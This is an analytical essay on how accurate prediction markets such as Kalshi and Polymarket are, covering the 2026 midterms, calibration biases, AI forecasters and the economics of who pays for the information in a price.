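Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. The next day, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that the markets' favorites had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98%. Nate Silver objected that polls and models had guided the markets, and that the better models had been more confident than the markets and "got there more quickly." Boniello (2026) reports the exchange in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*.

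The 98% figure is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because most American legislative races are not close. Picking the party that usually wins each seat would also have had a very high success rate. The figure also doesn't measure how confident the market was, since a favorite priced at 51 cents counts as much as one at 99.

On the question of who would control Congress, Silver's description holds up. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, collected the final forecasts. Morris runs one of the models, FiftyPlusOne, but the numbers are simple to compare:

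| Forecaster | Democrats win House | Democrats win Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

On all 95 days from August 1 to election day, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a better chance of winning each chamber than Kalshi did. In both 2024 and 2026, the forecasters that leaned further towards the eventual winner scored better. These were the markets in 2024 and two of the models in 2026. Each year there were only one or two outcomes, so the most confident forecaster on the winning side was bound to come first.

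Readers could use the market price without choosing a modeler in advance, an advantage that the scores don't measure. In August, they could not have known which model would turn out best. FiftyPlusOne was in its first year, and The Economist, which had a longer record, gave each party about an even chance of winning the Senate. The market price was never the best forecast in the table, but it was close to the best.

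Individual races provide many more outcomes to test forecasts against. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no more accurate than the models for most of the campaign. The markets did better as election day approached and the polls and forecasts became outdated. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, accepts that the markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days, but argues that forecasts matter more in early fall, when campaigns and donors are still deciding where to spend.

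That seems a fair point about usefulness, but the reason the markets improved is less clear. Traders can react to early-voting figures and late news that no pollster has time to measure. But much of the trading also happens late. In 2024, 63% of Kalshi's election trading took place in the last five days. So the late prices may have been better because more information was available or because more people had a reason to look for it.

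The House districts provide a second test of whether thin markets forecast badly. By August 10, 2026, bettors had staked $133 million on congressional races, and 460 of the 470 seats had active trading, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, compared Polymarket's prices on the day before the election with the forecasts of Silver's new model, FLIPR, in 415 districts. This time the market was ahead, scoring 0.0249 to FLIPR's 0.0285 (lower is better), as one would expect if too little money had been the problem in 2024. Both scores are tiny because most of the seats were safe. But the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. In 289 of the districts, the two forecasts were practically the same.

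### What the price adds to the polls

Traders read polls and models before they bet, so it is hard to tell what the market adds. A price that matches the polls may only reflect them.

Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, checked the prices for every 2026 primary that Kalshi or Polymarket covered. Candidates priced at 75% won about 75% of the time, apart from a small bias in favor of long shots. But Yglesias couldn't distinguish this success from that of someone who just assumed the polls were correct. In the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, for example, polls had Francesca Hong ahead, and traders made her an overwhelming favorite just before voting ended, but she lost. The traders had followed the polls and become more confident without adding any information.

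Primaries produced other surprises. Fortune (2026) reports that traders gave the television personality Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he finished third. Representative Thomas Massie had similar odds in a Kentucky primary and lost. A few failures chosen because they were surprising can't show that the prices were miscalibrated, and Yglesias's wider count suggests that they weren't. Fortune quotes Silver as saying that markets aren't a good substitute for polls and don't belong in models.

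Silver is clearly right that market prices are not a substitute for polls. If pollsters stopped work, traders would lose much of the information they rely on, and nobody has shown that prices would stay accurate. Deciding whether models should include prices would require testing whether a combination of the two beats the model alone, and none of these election comparisons did that.

### Inflation, unemployment and flu

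Economic statistics make better test cases than elections because they come out every month. According to Crane and Strumpf, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) found that Kalshi's markets predicted inflation and unemployment at least as accurately as the consensus of forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg. That consensus is a much stronger benchmark than a raw poll because the forecasters are professionals trying to predict the same number.

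But professionals have their own biases, which would lose them money if they traded on them. Crane and Strumpf cite Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), who found that Republican-affiliated economists make higher and less accurate growth forecasts when a Republican is president.

Even if market prices are at least as accurate as surveys, someone who has just read a new survey learns little from a price that agrees with it. The price would be more useful in the days between surveys, when only the price can respond to news.

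*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares a flu market with the models submitted to FluSight, a forecasting project run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The market ranked at the 17th percentile, so more than four-fifths of the models did better. FluSight's ensemble, which combines the models into one forecast, also beat the market on every measure.

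A poor forecast can still help if it contains something the better one lacks, as in the example of the two races. The study therefore mixed the two in varying proportions:

combined forecast = α × ensemble + (1 − α) × market

If the market price added useful information, the best value of α would be below 1. On the Brier score it was exactly 1, so the best forecast gave the market price no weight. On one other measure the best value was 0.82, but the improvement was negligible.

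Flu may be an unusually hard subject for a market. Public health agencies collect detailed data and specialists build models from it, so an amateur's hunch adds little. Hayek described the opposite situation, in which the important facts are scattered among people with local knowledge.

### Pooling forecasts without a market

People can also pool their knowledge by stating probabilities, without trading. The largest experiment on this was part of a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the early 2010s. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) describes how the organizers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 world events. Traders competed for a place in the rankings, and the others received Brier scores.

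The market beat a simple average of the stated probabilities. The researchers then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the averages further from 50%. Moving them away from 50% makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If five forecasters each have their own reason to think an event likely, and cautiously say 65%, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than that. After these adjustments, the teams' forecasts beat the market, most clearly in the early stages of long-running questions.

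A market does some of this weighting itself, as its advocates had argued, so it is not surprising that it beat a plain average and lost to a method that tracked who had been right. But traders in the experiment did not use real money, and an exchange with large stakes might attract better traders.

The tournament's best performers became known as superforecasters, and a company called Good Judgment now sells their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts with Polymarket's real-money prices on the day before the midterms. Over 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would have widened the gap.

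The sample is small, though, and Iowa alone accounts for more than a third of the difference. The superforecasters gave the Democrat there a 52% chance, Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. Neither expected the Democratic victory in South Carolina, which the superforecasters put at 30% and Polymarket at 26%. The superforecasters could also look at Polymarket's price before answering, so their result is better evidence that skilled people can improve on a market price than that they could forecast as well without one.

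### AI forecasters

AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as skilled people. In a contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled humans on another benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

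Comparing an AI with a market price is harder, because the result depends on what the AI was allowed to see. An AI that sees the price can match the market by repeating it. A smaller hint can also improve its score. *Foresight Arena* (2026) includes some older ForecastBench scores, where lower is better, in which the top language model scored 0.136 without the human crowd's forecast and 0.122 with it.

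An AI model that can't see the price may instead be at a disadvantage. Without access to the news, it has no information from after its training cutoff, while the market price can reflect new information until the outcome is known. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) deals with this by using the price on Manifold, a play-money site, at each model's training cutoff. Models can do poorly without the news. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273 on 208 questions, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also withholds the price. It gives models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions and compares their answers with base rates and with each other. That can show whether a model has any relevant knowledge about a question, but not whether it would beat a trader who reads the news.

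*AIA Forecaster* (2025) has the most informative comparison because it tests both how accurate each forecast is and whether combining them helps. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI system was more accurate than the market, and mixing in the price made the AI's forecasts worse. On harder questions from heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, but the best weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, was more accurate than either. With those weights, a price of 60% and an AI forecast of 75% would average to 65%.

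The AI was less accurate than the busy markets, but combining its forecasts with their prices still improved on the prices alone. The AI may have seen those prices, but merely copying them could not have produced the improvement. The comparison dates from November 2025, when AI forecasters were further behind skilled humans than they are now.

Trading is a more demanding test, because an AI earns nothing by copying the market price and has to beat it by enough to cover the fees. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him. A profit like that means the AI repeatedly found prices that were wrong, but it could have found them in neglected markets, or by reacting to news a few seconds before anyone else, rather than on the questions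 most readers care about.

When these programs trade, they also move the price towards their forecasts. This will make comparisons between AI and markets as hard to interpret as those between markets and polls, because the price will already include much of the information the AI uses.

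## When do market prices mislead?

Prices can be informative overall and still be wrong in a regular direction. Le, who found political prices sitting too close to 50 cents, measured such errors in 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. The measurement rests on one equation:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(price)

Here P is the rate at which contracts at a given price pay out, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. A price of 70 cents means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. If a is zero, the equation raises those odds to the power b, so the prices are right when b is 1. When b is above 1, favorites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. When b is below 1, the prices are too extreme. A nonzero a shifts every estimate towards Yes or No.

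For Kalshi's political contracts a week before resolution, Le puts b at 1.83. Raising 2.33 to that power gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, so a 70-cent contract has about an 83% chance of paying out, and a 30-cent contract about 17%. The slope b varies a good deal with the subject and the time left:

| Time to resolution | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
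| 3–6 hours | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1–2 days | 1.52 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 2–7 days | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

A slope of 0.69 means that a weather contract priced at 70 cents in its last hour has only about a 64% chance of paying out. Le hypothesizes that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast, and that strong convictions on both sides keep political prices near 50 cents.

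The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Kalshi's millions of political trades cover only about 850 events, and trades on the same event share an outcome. Accounting for this makes the margins of error roughly 50 times wider, and Le estimates that about half of the variation among the slopes is noise. Slopes for governors' races range from 1.19 to 4.02, depending on the time left. The 83% figure also assumes that a is zero. For political contracts, a is typically about 0.2 above or below zero, which would change the figure to 79% or 85%. Still, political prices on Polymarket are off in the same direction, with an average slope of 1.45.

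One of Le's findings is some evidence against the claim that markets do well by giving confident traders more weight. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the larger trades took place at less accurate prices. On Polymarket, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### How much do longshots lose?

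Bettors have overpaid for unlikely outcomes and underpaid for likely ones since at least the racetracks of the 1940s. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked for it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. They recorded each contract's closing price and its daily prices for up to ten days before the close.

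Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. The average return before fees was −20%, counting every purchase equally rather than weighting it by the money spent. An average calculated this way can be negative even though one trader's loss is another's gain. Suppose a Yes contract costs 5 cents and pays out 3% of the time. The buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the stake. Whoever bought No at 95 cents gains the same 2 cents, a return of 2.1%. The gain and loss cancel out, but the two percentage returns average about −19%.

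Makers lost 9.6% on average and takers lost 31.5%, after a fee that only takers paid at the time. Makers got better prices and bought fewer of the cheapest contracts. They earned 2.6% when they bought at 50 cents or more, but they too lost money on cheap contracts, which matters for explaining the bias.

Bürgi and colleagues disagree with Le about where prices mislead most. They found that the bias in politics was weaker than in most other subjects, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results probably differ because Bürgi and colleagues count each contract once a day, while Le's slopes give more weight to heavily traded contracts and large trades. Le also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

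On Polymarket, whether longshots lose or make money on average can depend on how the returns are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of all the money spent on them, though the margin of error includes zero. They lost 6% if every contract counts equally, but gained 4% if related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, are grouped into events and every event counts equally. Longshot returns were lower in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money. Politics and crypto showed the bias whether the averages were weighted by contract or by dollar. Sports showed no clear bias either way.

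### Why would unlikely outcomes cost too much?

People may overestimate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which traders disagree and choose whether to make or take offers. It fitted the data best when the average belief was about 9% of the way from the truth to 50%, so traders on average thought a 5% chance was 9%. Without this error, the model predicted that traders who made offers would earn their best returns on the cheapest contracts, but they actually lost money on those. This is decent evidence that people misjudge small chances, although a different model might fit the data without assuming so.

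Traders may also overpay for longshots because they like the gamble, even when they judge the chances correctly. A 5-cent contract pays 20 times its price if it wins, and someone might enjoy the chance of that payout enough to buy the contract knowing it is worth 3 cents. This would raise the price of a longshot just as misjudgment does, so it is hard to tell the two causes apart from prices alone.

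A third explanation is that traders disagree and have limited budgets. In Manski's model, this can keep a favorite's price too low even if the traders' average belief is correct and none of them bet for the thrill.

Makers' fear of better-informed customers could have a similar effect. A maker might add 2 cents to the price in case the buyer has seen news that the maker hasn't. That adds about 2% to the price of a 90-cent contract but 40% to the price of a 5-cent one.

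Some of the bias may come from a preference for betting that things will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bought too much Yes in markets that mostly ended in No. Makers profited from this, which helped cover their losses to informed traders.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested several possible causes against the trading records. Longshot buyers lost money in markets without fees, at every level of experience, and when they posted their own offers. Habitual longshot buyers did no worse than occasional ones. So neither fees, nor inexperience, nor a fixed group of reckless gamblers can fully explain the losses. A general tendency to overestimate small chances is also a doubtful explanation, given the result for sports, since traders should then overestimate them there too. Most likely, several causes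 contribute, and their mix differs between subjects.

Whatever the cause, someone could profit by buying favorites, which would make the prices more accurate. Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons this hadn't happened on Kalshi: the average return of 2.6% came with a standard deviation of 33%, most markets were too small to interest professionals, and nobody had yet published evidence of the bias.

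### Money tied up for months

Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No contract traded at around 96 cents, which would imply a 4% chance that he would. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) attributes the 4-cent discount to the wait for the payout. Buying $1,000 of No at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only after the money had been tied up for most of a year.

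On one account, a contract's price is its probability of paying out multiplied by a discount for waiting. If traders want 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar a year from now is worth about 95 cents today. Traders therefore have less reason to correct prices on distant events. A trader who knows that a 95-cent contract has a 98% chance of paying out next year can expect a return of only 3.2%, less than the 5% needed to make buying it worthwhile.

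Gebele and Matthes looked at contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and had never sharply reversed, and estimated the discount from the highest-priced of these. The prices implied that traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year. Some doubt about the outcomes surely remained, so the true discount may be smaller. Near-certain contracts were more underpriced the further they were from resolving, and adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency.

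Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money they hold. Kalshi does this, and Polymarket has paid 4% on some long-running markets. Prices for near-certain outcomes stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, though the exchanges differ in many other ways.

But waiting costs can't explain much of Le's political result. At 7% a year, a week's delay takes about a tenth of a cent off a 70-cent contract, and Le found a gap of 13 cents.

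### Fees, price steps and thin trading

During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi contracts traded only at whole cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.2% chance couldn't cost less than 1 cent, five times what it was worth. Anyone who wanted to bet against the event had to put up 99 cents to win 1 cent. Smaller price steps reduce this problem, and Polymarket allows steps of a tenth of a cent near $1.

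Kalshi's fee is a larger share of the stake on cheap contracts than on expensive ones. A taker pays about a third of a cent per contract at either 5 or 95 cents, which is nearly 7% of the price at 5 cents and 0.35% at 95 cents. Fees therefore make the losses on longshots worse, but they are far too small to account for a loss of more than 60%.

When trading is thin, the displayed price may also be one at which nobody can trade. Bürgi and colleagues cite a contract on whether US inflation for April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. The last trade had been at 28 cents, but Yes now cost 32, and only $33.60 worth was available at that price. If nobody trades for days, the last price may also predate important news, as Nechepurenko (2026) notes in *Price Discovery at the Boundary of Contractual Decidability*. The neglected House district contracts of 2024 suggest how poor forecasts can be when traders stand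 to make little money.

The favorite–longshot bias persists even in heavily traded contracts. When Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts by trading volume, the least-traded fifth had the strongest bias, but the most-traded fifth had about as much as those in the middle.

### Whether is not when

A sound price can still mislead when people read it as the answer to a different question. On February 21, 2026, Polymarket contracts on a US strike on Iran cost 20 cents for a strike by February 28, 63 cents for one by March 31, and 75 cents for one by December 31. The strike came on February 28. Someone who saw only the February price would have thought a strike unlikely, and they would have learned almost nothing about the date from the December price alone.

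Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, treat such a series of deadlines as a single forecast. The price for the last deadline implies a 75% chance that the strike happens by the end of the year. Dividing the 20% chance of a strike within the week by that 75% gives a 27% chance that the strike, if it happens, comes within the week. They separated whether from when for 282 series of contracts on geopolitical events and measured how much the prices improved on simple reference forecasts. The reference for whether an event would happen was how often such events happen, and the reference for when gave each remaining day an equal chance. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and the margin of error for that part includes zero.

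The prices implied dates that were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. In mid-January, the contract on a strike by January 31 had reached 78 cents, but it paid nothing. The day before the actual strike, the February 28 contract was down to 7 cents. For 42 other events whose prices implied a date, that date was typically 18 days too late.

Fan and colleagues also looked at 208 unscheduled events that did happen, such as military strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic talks. One day before the first news report, the main contract stood at 50 cents or more for 56% of the events it covered. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew, the share was 100%. The typical price was 97 cents for talks and meetings, but 32 cents for military strikes.

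The 56% shows how often someone who waits for a price of 50 cents will get a day's warning. It doesn't show that the prices were too low. If a forecaster gives ten events a 40% chance each and four of them happen, the forecasts were right, but none of the four would count as predicted. Polymarket's claim that its prices were on the right side of 50 cents 90.4% of the time a month ahead doesn't show how often they give warning, because about 74% of its Yes-or-No markets end in No. A site that priced everything at 1 cent would be on the right side about 74% of the time and never give any warning.

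Using the whole series of contracts with different deadlines helps somewhat. Fan and colleagues counted a 50% chance of an event within seven days as a warning. Of the warnings from the full series, 45% were right, compared with 24% of those from the single contract with the nearest suitable deadline. But the full series caught only 19% of the events, while the single contract caught 44%.

### Can readers correct for a known bias?

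Defenders of the markets can reply that a predictable error is harmless, because anyone who knows about it can adjust the price. Le's equation is meant to make such adjustments. They work best when the cause of the error is known and easy to measure, as with money tied up until a fixed date. Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount on some events and used it to correct prices on others, which removed 56% to 93% of the tendency for contracts further from settlement to be more underpriced.

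Even then, the adjustment lowered the forecasts' Brier score (lower is better) by less than 1% at every time horizon. Correcting a price changes every 70-cent contract to the same new number, so it doesn't distinguish the contracts that will pay out from those that won't. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found the same limit in markets on whether people would achieve their own goals, where prices are too optimistic. A correction learned from other markets improved the Brier score of day-old prices by 2.5% but made no detectable difference to final prices.

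Correcting a price can also make it less accurate if the bias isn't the one the reader expects. Applying the political slope of 1.83 to a 70-cent weather contract in its last hour would give 83%, when Le's weather slope implies 64%. The correction would increase the error from 6 points to 19. Bias can also change over time within a single subject. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found that traders overpriced longshots mainly when the day was still far off, and favorites in the last twelve hours. A simple correction brought no significant gain. The bias in sports contracts also changes as a game approaches. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) shows that parlays can be overpriced even when the single bets in them are not.

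Biases can also fade, particularly once traders have read about them. Bürgi and colleagues saw signs of a weaker bias in early 2025, and Le leaves open whether the slopes will hold. In Le's data, which end in 2025, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time. In Yglesias's count of the 2026 primaries, candidates at that price won about 75% of the time. Primaries may never have had the bias, or it may have disappeared by then, but applying Le's correction to them would have made good forecasts worse.

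Changing a 70% forecast to 83% improves the expected Brier score by 0.13², or about 0.017, if the political bias persists, and worsens it by the same amount if the bias has disappeared. A forecaster who thinks both cases are equally likely does best by going halfway, to about 76.5%.

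## Who supplies the information in a price, and who pays for it?

Correcting a wrong price usually takes research, and the money that other traders lose pays for it. An exchange normally adds no money of its own and charges a fee, so its traders as a group lose slightly.

This makes it surprising that anyone trades at all. Suppose someone offers to sell 1,000 contracts at the current price of 62 cents each. A buyer who knows that the seller is rational and trades only for profit should suspect that the seller has learned something bad about the contract. The buyer should then lower their estimate and decline. If the buyer still wants to buy, the seller should wonder why and withdraw the offer. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this argument, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. If all traders are rational, know this about each other, agree on how to interpret evidence and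 want only profit, private information won't lead them to trade.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a related problem in 1980. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, a trader who spent $1,000 researching the chance of a rate cut would find the contract already priced correctly and could not earn the $1,000 back. Nobody would then do the research, so prices could not reflect it. When information is costly, prices therefore have to be wrong often enough for traders to recover the cost of their research by correcting them.

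Both problems go away if some people are willing to trade at a loss. Economists call these people noise traders. They trade for fun, out of loyalty or by mistake. In the stock market, they include people who sell shares because they need cash. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that hardly anyone has such a reason to trade an event contract, so the people who lose money on these contracts are mostly those who wrongly think they know something.

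### How noise traders pay an informed one

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled how the money that uninformed traders lose reaches informed ones. The simplest version of the model has a single round of trading. One informed trader knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders buy or sell at random. Market makers see the total of the orders but not who placed them. They set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total, so on average they break even.

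The result depends on two quantities. One is σv, the standard deviation of the asset's value, which measures how uncertain everyone else is. The other is σu, the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order, meaning their purchases minus their sales. A 50-cent event contract will be worth either $1 or nothing, so its σv is 50 cents. Let σu be 200 contracts. (Kyle's asset has a bell-shaped range of possible values, so applying the model to an event contract is only an illustration.)

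For each contract of net buying, the makers raise the price by an amount λ, which works out at σv ÷ 2σu, or an eighth of a cent here. If the asset is worth D more than its starting price, an informed trader who buys x contracts expects a profit of

x × (D − λx).

The informed trader's expected profit is largest when they buy x = D ÷ 2λ contracts, which raises the price by D ÷ 2, half of the gap D between the starting price and the true value. Buying more would make every contract more expensive, including the ones the trader wanted anyway. For example, if the asset is worth 80 cents and the price starts at 50 cents, D is 30 cents. The trader buys 120 contracts, the price rises to 65 cents on average, and the expected profit is $18.

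Now suppose there is four times as much noise trading, so σu is 800. Any given order is more likely to be noise, so the makers move the price only a quarter as much in response. The informed trader buys 480 contracts instead of 120 and expects to make $72, but the price still rises to 65 cents on average. A single informed trader removes half of the uncertainty, measured as variance, however much noise trading there is. The trader's average profit over all possible values is σuσv ÷ 2, which rises from $50 to $200, and the noise traders pay all of it.

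More gambling therefore makes a single informed trader richer without making the price more accurate. In Kyle's version with many rounds of trading, the informed trader buys gradually, and the price contains all of the information by the end. Doubling the noise still doubles the trader's profit and leaves the prices unchanged.

### More noise, more informed traders

Extra noise can improve the price by making it worthwhile for more people to become informed. Suppose N traders all know the asset's value and place their orders separately. Each still holds back a little, but now the others take part of what one of them leaves. Together they move the price N ÷ (N + 1) of the way to the true value, so 1 ÷ (N + 1) of the variance remains. Each expects to earn

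σuσv ÷ ((N + 1) × √N).

Holden and Subrahmanyam found in 1992 that competing informed traders also trade aggressively when there are many rounds of trading, according to *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011).

If it costs $10 to learn the asset's value, people will pay to become informed until one more of them would earn less than $10:

| σuσv | Informed traders | Each earns | Uncertainty removed | Noise traders lose |
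|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | – | 0% | $0 |
| $100 | 4 | $10.00 | 80% | $40 |
| $400 | 11 | $10.05 | 92% | $111 |

In the first row, even a lone informed trader would earn only $5, so nobody pays the $10 for research and the price contains no private information. When the noise is $100, the noise traders lose $40 and informed trading removes 80% of the uncertainty. Quadrupling the noise to $400 brings in seven more informed traders, but the noise traders lose another $71 to remove only another 12% of the uncertainty. Nearly all the money they lose covers the cost of research, and in this model all 11 informed traders pay to learn the same fact. The money would be better spent if each informed trader learned something different.

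The reward is also limited to the contract with the noise trading, because σu in the formula is specific to that contract. If thousands of gamblers start trading a basketball game, studying basketball becomes more profitable, but a contract on a drug trial with a σuσv of $10 still attracts no one. Basketball money might still reach the drug-trial market in some other way.

Economists disagree about whether noise traders help in practice. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes both views. Noise traders may push prices away from the truth, so that a small market without them does better, or their absence may leave too little reward for collecting information. In Kyle's model, noise traders can only help, because their trades are random and the market makers know exactly how much to discount for them. Kyle also noted that noise would disturb prices if the informed trader disliked risk,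 as most people do.

### Gamblers, hedgers and buyers of information

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has invested in Polymarket, asked who should lose money in prediction markets. According to MyToken, he named three candidates: naive traders with bad opinions, "info buyers" who lose money on purpose to learn something, and hedgers who accept a loss to reduce a risk.

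In his post, Buterin mainly warned about the naive traders. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to* (2026) quotes him as saying that the exchanges were "over-converging" on sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which have "dopamine value" but little value as information. He worried that an exchange that depends on people with "dumb opinions" has a reason to "seek out" such people (quoted in Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be*) and build a community that encourages them, though he saw nothing immoral in winning money from them. He guessed that the companies had given in because the bets brought in revenue while cryptocurrency prices were low.

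Kyle's model suggests that informed traders have an incentive to trade only if someone else will lose to them. But an exchange collects fees from gamblers whether or not informed traders follow, so it has no particular reason to prefer gambling that improves a useful forecast.

Buterin would rather rely on hedgers. One of his examples, in Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Wants Prediction Markets To Replace Fiat, Not Fuel Gambling*, is an investor who uses election contracts to protect shares. Suppose the shares will lose $10,000 if a certain candidate wins, the chance of that is 40%, and a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins costs 42 cents. The investor buys 10,000 contracts for $4,200. If the candidate wins, the $10,000 payout covers the loss on the shares, and if the candidate loses, there is no loss to cover. Either way the investor is down $4,200, instead of facing a 40% chance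 of losing $10,000. On average the protection costs $200, which goes to whoever sold it, and the investor may be willing to pay that.

He also proposed contracts on the prices of everyday goods and services. An AI model on each user's device would analyze their spending and pick a basket of contracts to cover their future expenses. Both sides would be content with what they were buying, but the forecasts would mostly be of consumer prices, because hedgers, like gamblers, pay for information only about the things they trade.

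### Why so few people want to pay

Two years earlier, in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, Whitaker and Mazlish had argued that too few people had any reason to lose money on most questions. They divide the people in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps," who profit from better analysis. Savers put huge sums into shares because companies grow and the average investor can gain, whereas the average trader of event contracts loses the amount charged in fees. Paying interest on traders' money would help, but it would only make the contracts about as good as a savings account.

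Gamblers like quick results and events they already follow. At one point in late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Most questions a policymaker might ask take months to settle and are about events gamblers don't already follow.

Without savers or gamblers, sharps can only trade with each other, which brings back the no-trade problem. The sums are also too small to attract them. A trader who can make 1% in a $1 billion market earns $10 million, twice as much as one who can make 10% in a $50 million market. In a thin market, a contract might cost 50 cents when a sharp thinks it is worth 60, but $100 of purchases could be enough to raise the price to 60. The sharp would make only a few dollars and have an extra tax form to file.

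Whitaker and Mazlish replied that banks had already built products for hedging the risks people most want to cover. A fund manager who fears an election will hurt the shares the fund holds can buy protection against a fall in their price, whatever the cause. Kalshi's most popular contracts at the time were on Federal Reserve interest rates, which traders could already bet on in the futures market.

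Whitaker and Mazlish used Britain to test the usual explanation for why prediction markets were small, which is that gambling law was holding them back. Election betting is legal there, but the exchange Betfair offered only a few dozen markets outside sports, and people staked about as much on the US presidential election as on a single cricket match. This is decent evidence that demand was weak. They also predicted that the markets would not grow much even if every legal obstacle were abolished, but Kalshi alone now trades about $142 billion of contracts a quarter. Much of that is sports, where gamblers were always plentiful, so their account of who wants to trade has held up better than their forecast.

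### Buying a forecast directly

Someone who wants an answer can play the part of the missing gambler. The automatic market maker in Hanson's neutrino example does this at a cost that the buyer can cap in advance. It uses a formula that Hanson named the logarithmic market scoring rule. The sponsor chooses a number of dollars, b. If traders have bought Y Yes contracts and N No contracts, the price of the next Yes contract is

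e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The price starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy Yes. The larger b is, the more contracts it takes to move the price. Adding up the cost of each contract along the way shows that a trader who moves the price from P to Q gains b × ln(Q ÷ P) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − Q) ÷ (1 − P)) if it does not. A negative number is a loss.

Suppose b is $100 and a trader believes the event has an 80% chance of happening. Moving the price from 50 to 80 cents gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of about $19. Stopping at 60 cents would give an expected profit of $10, and going on to 90 would give $15. So the trader does best by moving the price exactly to their estimate.

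If a second trader then raises the price from 80 to 95 cents and the event happens, the second trader gains $17. The two have gained $64 between them, which is what one trader would have gained by moving the price from 50 to 95. The sponsor therefore pays for the overall improvement in the forecast, however many trades it took. If traders had left the price at 30 cents and the event happened, they would have lost $51 to the sponsor. The worst case for the sponsor is that traders move the price all the way to the right answer. The loss is then

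b × ln(1 ÷ 0.5) = b × ln 2,

or about $69.

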